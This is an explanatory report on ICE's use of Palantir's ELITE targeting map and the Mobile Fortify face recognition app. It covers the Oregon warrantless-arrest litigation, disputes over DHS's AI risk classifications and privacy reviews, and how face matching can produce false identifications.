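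J.B. appears to have given this testimony at the hearing, although Particle calls it a deposition, which is an interview under oath that lawyers conduct outside the courtroom. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* lists J.B. among the government witnesses who testified on December 2, 2025, and its entries up to early February mention no deposition. The court filed a transcript of that day's hearing on December 18.

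According to The Daily Beast, J.B. also said his team of nine to 12 agents had a goal of eight arrests a day, which superiors gave them orally. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* attributes the same figure to a different agent. Whichever agent said it, the goal would help explain J.B.'s preference for dense areas, because a team that needs eight arrests a day can't spend the morning waiting outside one doubtful address.

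According to Kasubhai's opinion of February 27, 2026, which Biometric Update describes at length, officers said the map shows people with an "immigration nexus." That phrase can mean as little as earlier contact with immigration authorities, and can cover people who immigrated legally and have since become citizens. The judge also pointed to testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking," "not accurate."

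ELITE's role in choosing the apartment complex in Woodburn is less clear. The team went there on "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office. One officer called the site "target rich" in a group chat, meaning that several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. Agents read out license plates at random for a colleague to check. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. They then tried to identify M-J-M-A- with a face recognition app, which gave no certain match. The agents later suggested that the van might have been involved in smuggling or trafficking, which the judge called unfounded and a pretext.

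The testimony is strong evidence that officers use ELITE to choose areas. It is weaker evidence that ELITE led to any particular Woodburn arrest, because agents were relying mainly on a license plate by the time they stopped the van.

### What the judge decided

Immigration officers may arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country illegally and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. Victor Cruz Gamez, the other plaintiff, told the court that ICE held him for three weeks even though he had a valid work permit and a pending visa application. According to Rush's (2026) Associated Press report, *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's a risk*, he is a 56-year-old grandfather who has lived in the US since 1999.

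On February 4, 2026, Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent first decides that the particular person is likely to escape. He also ordered the government to report on such arrests every 30 days. Columbia Gorge News noted that similar rules already applied in Colorado and Washington, D.C. The government argued that Lyons had fixed the problem with a January 28 memo telling agents to make and document this judgment each time. Kasubhai wasn't persuaded, because the memo didn't match what witnesses had described.

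The government appealed in April. On June 24 the judge let the case go ahead on behalf of everyone ICE has arrested or may arrest in this way in Oregon, according to Inside Class Actions' *Class Certification Granted in ICE Warrantless Arrest Lawsuit* (2026). The government appealed that decision too. Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons* describes the group's motion to dismiss the second appeal on the ground that the government hadn't asked for the required permission.

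None of these rulings bans ELITE or decides whether ICE may lawfully combine the data in it. ICE can still use the map in Oregon to decide where to send a team, and the injunction doesn't prevent it from picking people from the map and getting warrants before arresting them. Administrative warrants come from an ICE supervisor, not a court, so they aren't very hard to get. But when ICE arrests someone without a warrant, it can't use a pin on the map as a substitute for judging whether that person is likely to flee. If anything, a high confidence score should make a warrantless arrest harder to defend, since an agency that is sure where a person lives usually has time to get a warrant.

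### Why DHS says ELITE is not high-impact

A 2025 White House memo requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Many law enforcement uses count as high-impact by default, but an agency can decide that a particular one doesn't. DHS did this for 46 of its 205 active AI uses, including ELITE, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. ELITE was therefore not subject to the April 2026 deadline for agencies to adopt the precautions or stop using a high-impact system.

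DHS reasons that the AI only produces addresses in a standard form, that officers check the results, and that any arrest follows from a full investigation that includes human analysis. Varoon Mathur, a former White House adviser on AI, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see." Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the "principal basis" test "a pretty high definitional bar."

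DHS has a reasonable case if only the language model is under review. Copying an address out of a warrant is clerical work, and using a model for it doesn't by itself get anyone arrested. The case is much weaker for ELITE as officers use it. J.B. described addresses, and how likely they are to be correct, as the reason to go to one place rather than another. The agents in Woodburn followed a van before they knew who was in it, which isn't the careful investigation DHS describes. In its own entry, DHS also calls the tool's output "enriched leads," which suggests that the tool does more than tidy addresses.

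The memo covers only AI, though, and the map may not count as AI. An agency can therefore comply with the memo by assessing only the AI component of a much larger targeting system. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say it's unclear whether anyone can challenge how a system is classified.

### Privacy law and competition

The same analysts raise the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which requires a formal agreement when one agency's records are compared with another's in a "matching program." The agencies must also notify the people concerned and let them check the information before acting against them. ELITE seems to do something similar when it combines health department addresses with ICE's files, but the analysts found too little on the public record to tell whether it legally counts as a matching program. They found no public matching agreement and no sign that anyone on the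 map had received a notice. CMS and DHS signed an agreement on Medicaid data in 2025, but that doesn't show they met the Act's requirements.

Loftus reports that the government never published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE, although the law requires one. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, told Loftus that the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse and protecting privacy. An assessment might not have changed the tool, but the public would have learned where the addresses come from and who can see them.

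If ELITE was part of the ImmigrationOS order, ICE bought it without competitive bidding too. ICE can fairly argue that new tools have to work with its existing ones. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues reply that dependence on one supplier doesn't automatically justify buying more from it. That seems right, since otherwise the first contract would decide who got all the later ones. It is still unclear whether ICE broke competition law, partly because no outsider has established which order paid for what.

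### Twenty million people on a phone

In May 2026 a senior ICE official spoke about Palantir at the Border Security Expo, a trade show in Phoenix. According to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*, Palantir's systems effectively give ICE officials easy access to a list of 20 million people, and officials can find houses to raid and people to arrest faster than before. 404 Media spoke to four people who attended the event.

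The figure comes from a remark at a sales event, so it's best to treat it as approximate. The figure would make sense if the list includes everyone with an "immigration nexus" in the broad sense the Oregon officers described, but then the list would contain many people whom ICE has no power to deport.

Five ICE officials from different regions told Loftus that ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. ICE had just hired more than 12,000 people quickly, and an officer from that group said new hires could open ELITE "without full background clearance." The officials are anonymous, but they agree that officers with unfinished checks are on duty in all of their regions. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus.

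Two groups have sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. American Oversight, a watchdog organization, sued DHS, ICE, the IRS and two others on April 21, 2026, after all five failed to produce the records it requested on their use of Palantir's tools. Just Futures Law sued ICE and DHS after Cox's January story, seeking the Palantir contracts, unredacted messages between the company and ICE, and the training material for ImmigrationOS. The contracts could show whether ICE bought ELITE separately, and the messages might show whether Palantir knew that officers were using its map to look for crowded areas.

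## Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app used on the street

ICE and CBP officers carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by face or fingerprint. ELITE can lead officers to a neighborhood but can't identify the people they meet there. ICE began using Mobile Fortify on May 20, 2025, according to *Mobile Fortify*, the app's entry in DHS's AI inventory. Cox revealed the app five weeks later.

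### What happens during a scan

The officer photographs someone's face with a phone. The app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which normally checks people as they enter or leave the country. If the service finds no match, the officer can use the camera to scan the person's fingerprints, which the app compares with IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. These steps appear in a privacy threshold analysis, a form that DHS uses to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. 404 Media obtained the analysis through a public records request, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes it.

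When the search finds a match, the officer sees the person's name, birth date, nationality and alien number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered them deported. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026) also lists information about family members among the results, though the group couldn't tell what that includes. Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* describes a separate option, "Super Query," that searches several databases at once for people, vehicles, aircraft, boats, addresses, phone numbers and guns.

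ICE's part of the system only displays results. CBP runs the matching software, which the Japanese company NEC supplies. ICE states in the inventory that it did not "train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app.

### Why a search can return the wrong person

Face recognition software turns a photo into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the ones it has on file. Two photos of the same person almost never produce identical numbers, so whoever runs the system has to decide how close two lists must be to count as a match. Loosening that threshold means the software misses fewer people who are in the database but wrongly matches more strangers.

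Bad photos make mistakes more likely. Blur, shadow or a turned head changes the numbers that represent the face, which can make the right record a worse match and a stranger's record a better one. A traveler at a passport desk stands still in good light and looks at the camera, but someone officers have just stopped on the street may not.

Searching a larger database also makes false matches more likely. At a departure gate, CBP can compare a passenger with the few hundred people booked on the flight. Suppose the system is set so that one stranger in a million counts as a match. Among 300 people, the chance of a false match is about 0.03 percent. Among 200 million photos, the same setting would produce around 200 false matches per scan. A real system would use a much stricter setting for a search that big, but it would then miss more of the right people, especially when the photo is poor.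 If the database has no photo of the person, any match is wrong.

Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that face recognition works less well on darker skin and that Black migrants are also more likely to have it used on them. The accuracy study they cite tested programs that guess a person's gender, so it is only indirect evidence about programs that match faces to identities. ICE's January 2026 inventory entry gives no accuracy figure for any group, and no error rate for Mobile Fortify on the street is publicly known.

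### The leaks and the videos

Cox's first story, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, relied on internal ICE emails, one of which went to all ERO staff. The emails told officers to use the app on people they couldn't identify, and mentioned a "training range" where they could practice photographing faces. They also showed that ICE had taken a system built for border crossings and was using it inside the country.

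In the emails, ICE reminded officers that fingerprint matching was "currently the most accurate biometric indicator available" in the app, 404 Media reported. But according to the threshold analysis, the officer photographs the face first and takes fingerprints only if the face search finds nothing. A wrong face match would therefore end the search before the officer took fingerprints.

Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Cox that face recognition was "notoriously unreliable" and had already led to wrongful arrests. He also said that Congress had never authorized DHS to use it this way, an objection that better software wouldn't resolve.

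In July Cox described the app's user manuals in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. An officer could search those 200 million images from the street. The app also drew on records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, and ICE could later add data from commercial brokers. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gave a figure six times as large for the government databases behind the app. Both figures may well be right, since a database can hold many photos of one person and a scan may search only some of the photos.

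Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the app whether or not it works. He told Cox that a person who is asked for papers can choose to say nothing, but "with face recognition, your options are diminished." He also warned that making the app easier to use would make it easier to abuse. DHS and the State Department didn't respond to Cox, and the FBI referred him to ICE.

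By October 2025 Cox also had videos of ICE and CBP officers scanning people's faces. He described one in which an officer looks at his phone and then asks a boy to verify his name. CBP confirmed that its agents were using Mobile Fortify, but DHS, its parent department, said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods." The videos are good evidence that officers scan faces in public, though they can't show how often this happens or whether the results were correct.

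Members of Congress had also started asking about the app's accuracy. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using it. The House Committee on Homeland Security complained that ICE had deployed it "while still in beta testing," according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*.

### Two names for one woman

The best evidence of an error by the app comes from a CBP official's testimony, which Cox reported in January 2026 in 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Officers detained a woman during a 2025 raid in Oregon and scanned her face to identify her. The app returned two different names, both wrong. She is probably M-J-M-A-, whom agents tried to identify with a face recognition app during the Woodburn arrests, but AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify* dates the error to October 15, two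 weeks before those arrests.

ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media. A birth certificate has no photo, so an officer can't tell from the paper alone whether it belongs to the person holding it. But a face match can at best show which government record belongs to a person, and the immigration status in that record may be out of date if, for example, the person has since become a citizen.

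ICE's claim also conflicts with its own inventory entry, which describes the results as "possible matches." That is a reasonable description of face recognition results, and it's hard to see how a possible match could be definitive proof.

The Oregon case shows that the app can give an officer a wrong name during a real operation, and that such a mistake could easily go unnoticed. The app gave two names for one woman, which was an obvious sign of an error, but an officer who stopped after the first scan would have had only one name and less reason to doubt it.

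One case can't show how often the app gives a wrong name. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. An error rate of one in 10,000 would mean about ten wrong names, and a rate of one in 100 would mean about 1,000. One known case is compatible with either rate, especially since the public learned of it only because an official testified about it. To measure the rate, someone would have to check a large sample of street scans against identities established another way.

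### No right to refuse

According to the threshold analysis, ICE doesn't ask people for permission before a scan or let them refuse one. Officers can use the app on people they encounter and on those people's "associates," whatever their citizenship or immigration status. DHS keeps the photos and fingerprints for 15 years, even when they match nothing in its records or belong to a citizen scanned by mistake.

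In November 2025, a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked DHS's chief privacy officer to end the use of the app. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), the coalition objected that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify, although the app required one according to the threshold analysis.

DHS has defended the app in general terms, telling The Washington Post that it was under "formal privacy oversight," with "strict limits" on access to the data, its use and how long DHS keeps it, as Vanderbilt Law School notes. But the limit on keeping photos is 15 years, even for a photo that matched nobody, which is hard to call strict.

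According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reviewed records showing that DHS had also weakened its oversight before approving the app, by dismantling its centralized privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Illinois and Chicago make a similar complaint in their lawsuit about Directive 026-11, a 2023 policy that set rules for face recognition across the department.

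### A high-impact system with unfinished safeguards

DHS lists Mobile Fortify as high-impact AI, a label it declined to give ELITE. The label seems right, since a match can determine whether an officer lets someone go. It requires safeguards, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, an independent review, officer training and a way for people to appeal. In January 2026, eight months after ICE started using the app, its inventory entry still marked all of them "in-progress."

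DHS did not post an updated inventory until July, after the April 3 deadline for these safeguards had passed. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing sections for high-impact systems. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, asked what had happened between April and July to the systems that lacked this information.

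FedScoop's article doesn't mention Mobile Fortify, so it doesn't show whether someone the app misidentifies can now appeal. DHS changed the entries for some similar tools. ICE moved its license plate reader tool back to pilot status and deleted the information about the tool's safeguards, and CBP lowered the rating of a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason. ICE did not stop using Mobile Fortify at the April deadline, and Cox still described it as in use on US streets in June.

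### Local police and observers

By then DHS was extending face recognition to local police. CBP had released a simpler app, Mobile Identify, in November 2025 for police who carry out immigration enforcement under 287(g) agreements. After a scan, the officer sees an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go.

*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal DHS document about an app that would let police check a person's immigration status. The app, which ICE calls the Task Force Module, could go to more than 1,200 police departments in 32 states and search 250 million records, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Wessler called the document "embarrassingly cursory" and said police had no training for immigration decisions.

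Cox treats this app as separate from Mobile Fortify, while Biometric Update, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, thinks it is probably the same app. It may also be past the planning stage. The DHS document gives a launch date of September 24, 2025, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026), an NPR report, says that some departments already had it.

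People who observe immigration operations say the scans have had consequences for them too. In January 2026, a Border Patrol agent allegedly told an observer in Minneapolis that face recognition had identified them. Three days later, DHS reportedly revoked the observer's membership in Global Entry, which lets approved travelers pass through border checks faster. Three observers similarly alleged in a federal lawsuit in July that DHS illegally recorded them and took away their trusted traveler status, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026).

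The timing in the Minneapolis case is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the scan led to the decision. The DHS inventory is little help because, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, it doesn't describe how the app connects to trusted traveler programs.

### The app's status in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, no known court order restricted the app, either in the Illinois and Chicago case or in the observers' lawsuit. The Oregon injunction on warrantless arrests doesn't stop officers there from scanning faces.

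DHS wants to broaden these searches. WIRED reported in February that the department planned a single system to compare faces, fingerprints and iris scans across its agencies, although it would first have to make incompatible databases work together. According to Biometric Update's *Mobile Fortify*, Senate Democrats have instead proposed a bill to bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.
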